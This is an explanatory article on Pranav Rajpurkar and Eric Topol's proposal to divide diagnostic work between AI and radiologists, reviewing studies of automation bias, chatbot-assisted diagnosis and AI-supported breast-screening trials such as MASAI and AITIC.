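# Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol on dividing medical work between AI and doctors

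## The argument and the three proposed workflows

Role separation is a proposal for hospitals to give artificial intelligence (AI) and doctors different steps of diagnostic work, or different patients, instead of showing a doctor the AI's opinion on every case. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued for it in 2025, first in a newspaper and then in a radiology journal. Rajpurkar is an associate professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, where his laboratory develops medical AI. Topol is a cardiologist and an executive vice president of Scripps Research, a biomedical institute in California, and has written several books on technology in medicine.

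Rajpurkar also has a commercial interest in the question. He and his father, Samir Rajpurkar, founded a2z Radiology AI in 2024, as Orenstein reported in *Getting Along With AI* (2025). The company is building software to detect hundreds of findings in a single scan, and a hospital that uses AI to read more of its scans is a likely customer.

### Reading a scan, with and without AI

A scan reaches the radiologist with the treating doctor's request, which gives the reason for the scan and some of the patient's history. The radiologist examines the images, compares them with older ones and writes a report. The report usually ends with an "impression", a short conclusion that names the likely diagnosis and any follow-up the patient needs.

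Radiologists may read the same image differently depending on what they know about the patient. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, a physician recalls that a chest radiologist would call an X-ray with a faint smudge normal if the patient was a straight 50-year-old man, but would diagnose PCP, a pneumonia that strikes people with AIDS, if the patient was a 26-year-old gay man. An AI that sees only the image lacks this context.

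Some AI tools for radiology mark possible disease on the image, some move urgent scans up the radiologist's worklist, and some draft the report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 radiology models, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, but only a few AI products may operate without a physician reading the image. Most of the rest are assistive AI, meaning the doctor sees the output and makes the final judgement. That judgement can be hard to make well because, as Knowable Magazine explains, a radiologist deciding whether to veto a finding typically has little insight into how the neural network produced it.

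Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a human or AI reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. How far to trust a particular result depends on both figures and on how common the disease is. Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 1,000 screening scans, 10 of which show disease. It flags 9 of the 10, and it also flags 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Only 9 of its 108 alarms are right, about 8%, but 891 of the 892 scans it clears are healthy. Nina Kottler, a radiologist at the practice group Radiology Partners, told Orenstein that where disease is rare, AI is more reliable for ruling it out than for finding it. But the tool's record on cleared scans is so high largely because the disease is rare. Software that cleared all 1,000 scans without analyzing them would be right 99% of the time and would miss all 10 patients with the disease.

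Doctors may give an AI's output less weight than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation neglect, or accept the output when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. Five radiological societies call similar errors under-reliance and over-reliance in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, and warn that either can lead to both missed disease and false alarms.

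### From the op-ed to the editorial

Rajpurkar and Topol's op-ed, "The Robot Doctor Will See You Now", appeared in the New York Times on 2 February 2025. In passages reproduced in gutsandgrowth's blog post *The Future of Medicine* (2025), they suggest that the medical community may be mistaken in hoping that doctors and AI together would be "the best of both worlds", because a growing body of research has found that AI outperforms doctors even when the doctors use it as a tool. MIT News notes that their evidence included a study by MIT researchers of radiologists reading chest X-rays (the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues). A companion post in Topol's newsletter, "When A.I. Alone Outperforms the Human-A.I. Partnership", lists several studies of this kind. When a reader objected that the op-ed only scratched the surface, Topol replied that he could cover only so much in 900 words and that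 it was all "a work in progress".

The fuller version came on 29 July 2025 in an editorial in the journal *Radiology*, "Beyond Assistance: The Case for Role Separation in AI-Human Radiology Workflows". Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Doctors and researchers expected a doctor with AI to do better than either alone.
2. Studies have often failed to find that gain.
3. One reason is that doctors misjudge when to trust the AI, sometimes ignoring it when it is right and sometimes following it when it is wrong.
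4. Hospitals should therefore stop asking doctors to make that judgement on every case, and should divide the work.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal. Dividing the labour is a sensible response if this is a lasting feature of how people work with machines, but if it comes from unfamiliarity, training might fix it. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, drew the second conclusion from the same kind of study. The op-ed itself had called for medical training to teach doctors when to rely on AI and when on their own judgement, but by July Rajpurkar and Topol were putting the division of labour first.

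There is also a gap between the third step of the argument and the fourth, because the failure of assistive AI does not by itself show that good rules exist for dividing the work. Under role separation, someone still has to decide when to trust the AI, and with which parts of the work or which patients. The department makes that decision in advance by setting a rule, instead of leaving it to a radiologist on each scan. That could well be an improvement, since a department can test a rule, unlike a radiologist's hunch, on thousands of old scans before using it.

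Rajpurkar and Topol qualify their argument. Topol said in the RSNA release that it was "still early" for a definitive assessment, and the editorial rejects both complete automation and fully integrated assistance. They attribute the slow uptake of AI in American radiology partly to psychology, but also to liability worries, unclear workflows, misaligned incentives and payment models that give practices little reason to adopt it. They call for pilot programmes in working clinics to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes, with the results shared openly.

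### Two ways to divide the steps

In the AI-first sequential model, the AI does an opening step and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the usual example, software writes a short history from the patient's electronic record for the radiologist to read before looking at the images. According to a summary of the editorial on Kent Hospitals' website, Bhayana and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write histories for CT requests from doctors' clinical notes. The patient's primary cancer diagnosis appeared in 99.5% of the GPT-4 histories, compared with 89% of the ordinary ones, and radiologists preferred the GPT-4 versions 89% of the time.

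When used this way, the AI offers no opinion on the image, so the radiologist has no machine diagnosis to follow or dismiss. But a history that leaves out an old tumour can mislead a radiologist as badly as a wrong finding. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol wrote that AI must get substantially better at managing context before radiology departments can deploy such systems widely. One of the studies behind this concern, by Johri and colleagues, found that AI became less accurate when it had to reason across scattered pieces of information.

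In the doctor-first sequential model, the radiologist interprets the scan first, and the AI then does tasks such as drafting the report or suggesting follow-up. Rajpurkar and Topol justify this order by arguing that complex pattern recognition, clinical judgement and the weighing of context "remain best suited to human expertise". One of their examples is a language model by Zhang and colleagues that condenses a radiologist's detailed findings into a structured impression. Kent Hospitals puts its precision at 84%. Another is ReXplain, which turns a radiologist's findings into a video that explains them to the patient. The evidence for ReXplain is thin so far, consisting of an early study in which physicians gave favourable opinions of it.

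Of the three workflows, this one best protects the radiologist's judgement, because the radiologist finishes interpreting the scan before the AI contributes anything. For the same reason, the AI cannot catch a tumour that the radiologist missed. The workflow saves time and makes reports clearer. But with a precision of 84%, the impressions have to be checked, and a tired radiologist might sign them unread, which would bring back automation bias at the end of the process.

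Both sequential models divide the steps within a case. Every patient's scan still gets a radiologist's reading.

### Dividing the patients

In the case allocation model, the hospital sorts scans by complexity and clarity. AI alone handles some, a radiologist alone handles others, and the two share the rest. This is the only one of the three workflows in which some patients get a result from a scan that no clinician has looked at, which is known as autonomous reading. Carey reports that Rajpurkar and Topol favour this model, and Rajpurkar had already called it "the most promising approach" in an interview that May.

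Rajpurkar and Topol distinguish three forms of case allocation. In the first, AI clears the scans it classes as healthy and passes only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays by itself in Europe, works this way. In the second, risk-based reader allocation, an AI risk score determines how much human attention a scan receives. In the Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI, one or two radiologists read each mammogram, depending on the score, so a human may still see every scan under case allocation. The third, dynamic complexity-based allocation, routes each case by how difficult it appears.

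Rajpurkar later proposed a more specific routing rule in a 2025 keynote, summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026). AI would read the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure themselves. Confidence here means, roughly, that the model's estimated probability of disease is close to zero or one.

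The rule needs more detail than the summary gives. Rajpurkar also reported that doctors did worse when they saw the output of an uncertain AI. If the AI handles every case it is confident about, doctors who are puzzled by the remaining cases will see only its uncertain opinions, which are the harmful kind. A workable version therefore seems to need two confidence thresholds. The AI would read alone above a very high threshold, and its output would stay hidden below a lower one. Doctors would see its advice only between the two.

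None of the workflows is meant to be permanent or exclusive. Rajpurkar gives the example of a trauma centre that uses the AI-first model to review chest X-rays overnight and switches to the doctor-first model when teaching residents, the doctors in specialist training. He said that a department should ask "Which model when?" and that frontline radiologists will probably come up with hybrids he and Topol have not imagined.

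In the overnight half of the example, the AI interprets chest X-rays, which is more than collecting the patient's history. If the radiologist then reads the same images with the AI's verdict in view, the workflow is very hard to distinguish from the assistive AI that Rajpurkar and Topol want to replace, and the same two biases can return. Whether an AI-first workflow separates the roles therefore depends on which step the AI takes first. Rajpurkar and Topol concede, in a phrase quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI*, that the boundaries between the models will "often blur".

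### Earning responsibility in stages

If AI is to work alone on some patients, someone has to decide when it is good enough. In *A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems* (*Lancet*, 2025), Rajpurkar and Topol propose a certification modelled on medical training, an idea they returned to in the *Radiology* editorial. A new system would start with limited responsibility under close supervision and take on more as it proved safe, much as a hospital lets a trainee doctor do more unsupervised over time.

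Rajpurkar and Topol do not think the FDA can run clinical certification alone. Rajpurkar would have the agency keep overseeing safety, while certification would examine how a system performs in a real workflow, which goes beyond a regulator's traditional scope. He suggests giving that work to independent certification bodies, or to consortia with clinical, technical and implementation expertise.

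The argument for role separation lacks a way to establish which work an AI can safely do without a doctor, and the pathway would provide one. But the comparison with a trainee is imperfect. A senior doctor reviews a trainee's cases and sees the mistakes, whereas when an AI clears scans that nobody else reads, its misses come to light only if a patient falls ill or someone audits a sample of those scans. A certifying body would therefore have to require such audits for as long as the system was in use.

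The *Lancet* title refers to generalist medical AI, which Rajpurkar and Topol had helped describe in a 2023 *Nature* paper. Most medical AI at that time was trained for one or two tasks, such as finding breast cancer on mammograms. Harvard Medical School's *Can Jack-Of-All-Trades AI Reshape Medicine?* called these systems "narrow specialists". A generalist system handles many tasks and several types of data. Rajpurkar's standard is the range of work that a senior medical resident can manage. "We're not there yet," he said in July 2025, and he expects the whole discussion to change when such systems arrive.

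Rajpurkar told Orenstein that the evidence that doctors misuse AI advice comes from relatively narrow tools, and that generalist models "might completely change this equation" by making new kinds of cooperation possible. A radiologist might learn to work with one broad system more easily than with a dozen single-purpose tools. That would weaken the third premise of the argument and bring back the partnership that role separation is supposed to replace. Rajpurkar was candid about this limit of his evidence, but the caveat also promotes his own company's product, which he gave as an example of a generalist system. He added that nobody yet knows how it will turn out.

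### Topol's position, 2019 to 2026

Topol has held for years that machines should take over some medical work completely. In 2019, when his book *Deep Medicine* came out, he told Park in *Cardiologist Eric Topol on How AI Can Bring Humanity Back to Medicine* that AI in medicine "will always need human backup". In the same answer, he said that a machine could diagnose a skin rash autonomously, and that doctors should let machines do whatever they do better and concentrate on serious conditions such as cancer. He was outlining the approach that the editorial named case allocation six years later.

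In his later *Daedalus* essay, *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026), he wants AI to do the initial review of medical images and produce comprehensive reports, which supervising physicians would still review. He also thinks large language models are not ready for broad medical use, and he worries about medical errors when patients use generative AI directly with too little oversight from clinicians.

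The essay does not mention role separation, and its plan for imaging does not fit well with the editorial. A physician who reviews a finished AI report must decide whether to believe it, a task radiologists are said to do badly. The essay also presents MASAI as a success for radiologists working with AI support, whereas the summary from Kent Hospitals lists the trial under case allocation. Both descriptions are fair because the AI sorted the mammograms and also assisted the radiologists who read them. This makes the trial hard to use as evidence that dividing the work is better than sharing it.

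In *Healthcare Is AI's Hardest Test* (2026), Topol told Warr that he still thought the combination of doctors and AI was "likely to win out," though he was less confident of this than in 2019. He cited five studies in which AI alone had outperformed physicians who had AI as a tool. He also cited a test of ChatGPT as a triage adviser, published the month before, in which it misjudged more than half the cases and told some patients who urgently needed an emergency room to stay at home.

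## Experiments on doctors working with AI

Some of the op-ed's evidence came from an experiment that Rajpurkar helped run. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and found that the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The paper first came out in 2023, and its conclusions were the same in the latest revision, from August 2026.

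### The chest X-ray experiment

Most of the radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals, and 33 were on staff at VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare group. They read the X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of 14 common findings, using only the image.

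The team varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw contextual information (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which gave four conditions. In the largest group, 159 radiologists read 60 cases each, 15 per condition. The VinMec radiologists read each of 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. The other 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. For each finding, the radiologist gave a probability and recommended for or against follow-up.

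Most of these findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history. A participant who spotted something the panel had missed would be scored as less accurate.

By that measure, the AI alone beat 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical blend of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own would have beaten 86%. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but brought them no closer to the panel's. Contextual information, which the AI never had, did bring them closer to the panel's, though only by 4%.

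The average stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

### Two errors in weighing the evidence

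Someone who knew exactly how much a prediction was worth would not do worse, on average, for having seen it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the mistakes that could explain the losses. They used a standard model of how people update their beliefs, written in odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not):

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

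The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. An ideal radiologist would set both b, the weight on this evidence, and d, the weight on their own opinion, to 1, and would count only what the AI adds to what they already know. Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far less weight than their own opinion. This is called automation neglect.

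The model fitted best with the added assumption that radiologists treat the AI's assessment as independent of their own, even though both are based on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect.

An example with invented numbers shows how the errors work. A radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 0.25. The AI's evidence, taken by itself, multiplies those odds by 12, which raises them to 3, or a 75% chance. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight multiplies by the square root of 12, about 3.5, and arrives at 46%.

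Suppose the AI is reacting largely to a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, so its result should raise the odds by a factor of only 4. The correct probability is then 50%, and a radiologist who gives the AI full weight overshoots to 75%. One who gives it half weight reaches 46%, which is close only because the two mistakes happen to offset each other.

They don't always offset each other. Suppose the AI gives a rare finding a probability of 30%, well above the usual rate. A radiologist who treats this as fresh evidence will raise their estimate. But if the AI normally gives 70% to real disease that looks like this, 30% is a reason for doubt, and the radiologist should lower their estimate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that in 22.5% of readings the overlap reversed the meaning of the AI's prediction in this way, and that the AI made radiologists less accurate in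 those readings.

Signal dependence neglect matters more to the case for role separation than automation neglect does. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, in their model, a doctor who only errs by giving the AI too little weight still does better with it than without it. Automation neglect by itself is therefore not a reason to hide the AI's output from doctors. The harm comes from misjudging what the output adds to what the doctor already knows. However, the team did not preregister this part of the analysis, and it relies on a statistical reconstruction of what each radiologist already knew.

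### From the errors to a division of cases

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case. Their policy uses the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. They weigh the harm of wrong decisions against about $10 of radiologist time per patient, and treat a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis. This calculation uses the radiologists' measured performance directly, so it doesn't depend on the model of their errors being right.

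The answer resembles Rajpurkar and Topol's case allocation model. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who had its help, and the help did not make them faster. Radiologists did better without the AI when it was uncertain. That leaves few cases for radiologists to read with AI help. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, which is low for any serious disease. If a miss is very costly, radiologists would handle 51% of cases, most of them without AI. Compared with radiologists working alone, the policy could reduce the cost of wrong decisions and save about $4.90 of radiologist time per patient.

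Those savings assume that the hospital is looking for one finding at a time. A chest X-ray can show many, and a person may still need to check the heart on a scan that the AI has confidently cleared of opacity. The calculation therefore supports dividing the work by finding more directly than by patient.

### Which radiologists benefit

A hospital could reserve assistive AI for the doctors it helps if it could identify them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues looked for these doctors among 140 radiologists from the same experiment. Rajpurkar was also an author of this paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

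Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's error as the distance between the radiologist's estimate and the panel's probability, on a scale of 0 to 100. Without AI, the radiologists' errors ranged from 6 to 14 points. The effect of AI ranged from making a radiologist's error about 1.3 points larger to making it 1.4 points smaller. Years of experience, a specialty in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who improved, and skill did not reliably predict it.

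When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill and their improvement with AI on separate patients, the strong link they had seen between the two disappeared. Measuring both on the same patients can make it look as if AI helps weak readers most, because a radiologist who has bad luck on a scan will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI.

The AI's accuracy mattered more. When the probability it gave was within 20 percentage points of the panel's, radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors grew by about 17. The AI rarely made such large mistakes, but the radiologists often failed to recognise them.

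Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, has since qualified the finding on skill. He analysed all 227 radiologists and added a measure of calibration, the gap between how confident a radiologist is on average and how often they are right. Among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated gained more from AI, and among equally well-calibrated ones, the less accurate gained more. The differences are small, at 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points for each standard deviation. The link with calibration is no longer statistically significant when Martin uses only readings with clinical history, which are closest to normal practice. Still, it makes sense that people who know how often they are right would be better at deciding when to defer to AI, and calibration may be easier to teach than diagnostic skill.

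### Following wrong advice

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight on average, but researchers have found the opposite problem in mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

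| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were less affected, but even the most experienced group lost almost half its accuracy. These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they do not show whether the radiologists would have done better without AI.

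A newer pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham does include unassisted reading and used a commercial product. As AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports, ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then again with it six weeks later. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. But on healthy scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Eye tracking also showed that readers fixated slightly less on the cancers the AI had missed.

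The pattern differs by task. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers, found that false alarms from the AI cut inexperienced readers' share of "unremarkable" ratings from 63% to 23% but did not change that of very experienced readers. A department therefore cannot assume that its senior staff are either immune or as vulnerable as its trainees.

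### Doctors with a chatbot

The best-known experiment outside radiology is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either GPT-4 plus their usual reference sources or those sources alone. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders scored their reasoning as well as their final diagnoses, without knowing which physicians had GPT-4.

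Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But Goh and colleagues had carefully developed the prompt for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used such a chatbot once or never. The researchers suggested training doctors in prompting or building the prompts into the software. They also warned against taking the result as support for diagnosis without a physician, since clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts of each case.

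*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* had more encouraging results. It randomly assigned 92 physicians to work on cases about managing a patient's care with or without GPT-4, and those with GPT-4 did modestly better.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when the human was better alone and hurt when the AI was. This fits the GPT-4 trial but not one result from the chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain, but seeing its prediction still made them worse.

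The meta-analysis also uses a demanding test. A doctor with AI can fail it by doing worse than the AI alone, yet still do better than a doctor without AI. The comparison with a doctor working without AI is the one that matters wherever the law or the hospital requires a doctor to make the decision.

### Would training solve the problem?

Langlotz, who collaborated with Agarwal's team on the chest X-ray experiment, thinks results like these show a need to train clinicians rather than separate them from AI. The experiment does not rule this out. Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the cases "unless these mistakes can be corrected", and calculate that if radiologists combined the evidence properly, many more patients should go to radiologists assisted by AI. Their participants had received some instruction, including a video, figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 sample X-rays with its output.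 This short introduction was not enough, but the experiment did not test a longer course or months of feedback.

A better interface seems to help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 that gives its own assessment, compares it with the doctor's and comments on the differences. They tested it on 70 clinicians, using the same kind of cases and scoring as the GPT-4 trial. Scores were 85% for clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first and 82% for those who committed to an answer before seeing it, compared with a baseline of 75% without AI.

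That baseline came from the initial answers of the clinicians who consulted the AI second, so some of their improvement could have come from taking another look at the case. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), which was not significantly different from either group's score. The interface closed most of the gap between the doctors and the AI, but doctors using it did not measurably outperform the AI alone.

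The transcripts also suggest a weakness in the doctor-first model. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but its analysis seemed to lean towards those answers anyway. A second opinion is less useful if the first has influenced it, and doctors already tend to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team ran a trial with 58 physicians in Pakistan. LUMS, his university in Lahore, reports that those using GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, against 43% for those using conventional resources. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the preprint of the trial, states that all the participants had been trained to use large language models. The trial therefore measures how much access to GPT-4o helps trained doctors. It can't show whether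 training is why they gained more than the untrained Americans, who had gained almost nothing from GPT-4. The Pakistani physicians also started from a much lower score than the Americans and had a newer model.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan gave physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course either sound suggestions from GPT-4o or suggestions with deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants were free to ignore the chatbot, but about 70% consulted it, and those given the flawed advice scored significantly lower. The trial did not include untrained doctors, who might have done even worse.

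Langlotz is probably right that the disappointing results of 2023 and 2024 did not reflect a fixed limit on what doctors can do with AI. His stronger claim, that training makes separation unnecessary, remains untested. Testing it would take a trial that randomises doctors to receive training or not and gives both groups the same AI. In radiology, the trial would also need to use images, because the newer trials all used written cases. In those cases doctors could read the chatbot's reasons, whereas CheXpert gave only a number.

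### What simulated reading leaves out

All these experiments took place away from patients, and some created conditions that a hospital would not accept. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying Dratsch and colleagues' figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Radiologists would soon stop trusting a product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms. A simulation also cannot show whether patients live longer, or how doctors behave when a missed cancer could lead to a lawsuit.

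Short experiments also don't show how doctors' habits change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham's *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Across more than 100,000 real scans, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

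This looks like automation neglect fading with experience, which would favour Langlotz, but radiologists would also reject fewer of the AI's findings if they had stopped checking them. Stable mortality is reassuring, but it could hide a modest rise in wrong diagnoses. The radiologists also never settled on a common way of working. Some rejected half the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all.

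Simulations usually contain a far higher share of scans with disease than a normal working day, and that can change how readers judge a scan. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that sorting by AI could have the same effect in a real clinic. If software removes the scans that are probably healthy, cancers make up a larger share of what remains, and radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold for calling a scan suspicious. Under case allocation, radiologists wouldn't see the AI's opinion, but they would still know that the AI had sent them the scan.

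## Trials and deployed systems that divide the cases

Researchers have tested the division of cases most thoroughly in breast screening. Nearly all the scans are normal, and in European programmes two radiologists usually read each one, so AI could save them a lot of reading. The *Radiology* editorial's main example of case allocation is the Swedish trial MASAI. Screening with AI in that trial found more cancers with far less reading, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

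### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI team randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

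The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists switched these marks on after examining the image themselves. They were told to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the alarm was obviously false.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the results of two years of follow-up.

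| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading. It is harder to tell whether the extra diagnoses helped the women, because screening also finds slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and tend to have a worse prognosis.

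The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The team had set out to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the trial narrowly met that target. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) overstates the result by crediting the AI with "a 12% reduction".

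The rise in sensitivity may partly reflect the detection of harmless tumours. In a screening trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding a harmless tumour raises it as much as finding a deadly one. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra tumours would probably not have come to light before the next screening round. However, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and Hernström and colleagues saw no increase in low-grade in situ tumours, the kind least likely to progress.

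### Routing or assistance?

The AI in MASAI both routed the scans and advised the radiologists. Routing explains the saved work but can hardly explain the extra cancers found, since each scan in the AI group was read by one radiologist or the usual two. The gain in detection most likely came from the AI's scores and marks, which are a form of assistive AI.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, as they explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an analysis of the trial's first 80,000 women. Radiologists should miss fewer cancers when they know that a scan is high-risk, and raise fewer false alarms when they know that it is low-risk.

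This makes MASAI an awkward example for role separation. Rajpurkar and Topol want to divide the work because radiologists misjudge AI advice, but the radiologists in MASAI seem to have used the advice well. They were also willing to overrule it, recalling only 39% of the 655 women whose scans the AI flagged as extra high risk. Recalling all of them automatically would have sent about 400 more women for tests.

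The radiologists may have improved with practice. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists came to trust the AI as follow-up tests confirmed its findings. The change could also be due to chance, but it is more consistent with Langlotz's view that doctors can learn to work with AI than with a permanent failure to do so.

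Blackstone (2026), in *AI Reads First*, uses MASAI to argue against radiologists who want AI to do their paperwork and leave the images to them. The trial is good evidence that AI should help with the images, but much weaker evidence that it should read any of them alone.

### What clearing scans without a radiologist would cost

Suppose, as an illustration, that 100,000 women have mammograms and 600 of them have cancer. AI alone clears the 60,000 scans with the lowest risk, and 12 of the women whose scans it clears have cancer. That is one missed cancer in every 5,000 cleared scans, and 2% of all the cancers.

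The share of cleared scans that are truly normal is called the negative predictive value. Here it is 99.98%, but it would be 99.4% even if all 100,000 women were cleared without anyone reading their scans. Kottler's point about ruling out rare disease therefore helps a woman who wants to know how far to trust her result, but a hospital choosing between products needs to know how much better the AI does than chance. Clearing 60,000 scans at random would miss about 360 cancers, thirty times as many as the 12 the AI in the example misses. That difference measures the software's skill, and it is largely invisible in the negative predictive value.

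The net loss is also smaller than 12, because radiologists miss cancers too. If a radiologist would have caught six of the 12, clearing the scans means six fewer diagnoses and 60,000 fewer readings, or 120,000 fewer where two radiologists read each scan. The time saved could lead to more diagnoses if radiologists spent it on difficult cases.

MASAI provides real figures close to these. In the analysis by Lång and colleagues, 30,464 scans scored between 1 and 7, about three-quarters of those in the AI group. Radiologists, each reading alone, found six cancers in these scans, about one per 5,000 scans and 2.5% of all cancers found in the AI group. If the AI had cleared these scans without a radiologist, the programme would have missed those six cancers.

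The radiologist may have overlooked other cancers, perhaps because the low score was reassuring. Radiologists also recalled some women in the trial because they had reported a symptom such as a lump. Software that analyses only the image cannot take symptoms into account, so a programme that used it to clear scans would need another way to identify these patients.

### A trial in which AI cleared scans alone

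The Spanish trial AITIC tested autonomous reading directly, using the same version of Transpara and the same cut-off of 7. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the team assessed each of 31,301 women's scans under two strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the AI strategy, software alone classed 19,917 low-risk scans as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

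The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard strategy, and required 64% less reading. But the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, more than the trial's noninferiority standard allowed.

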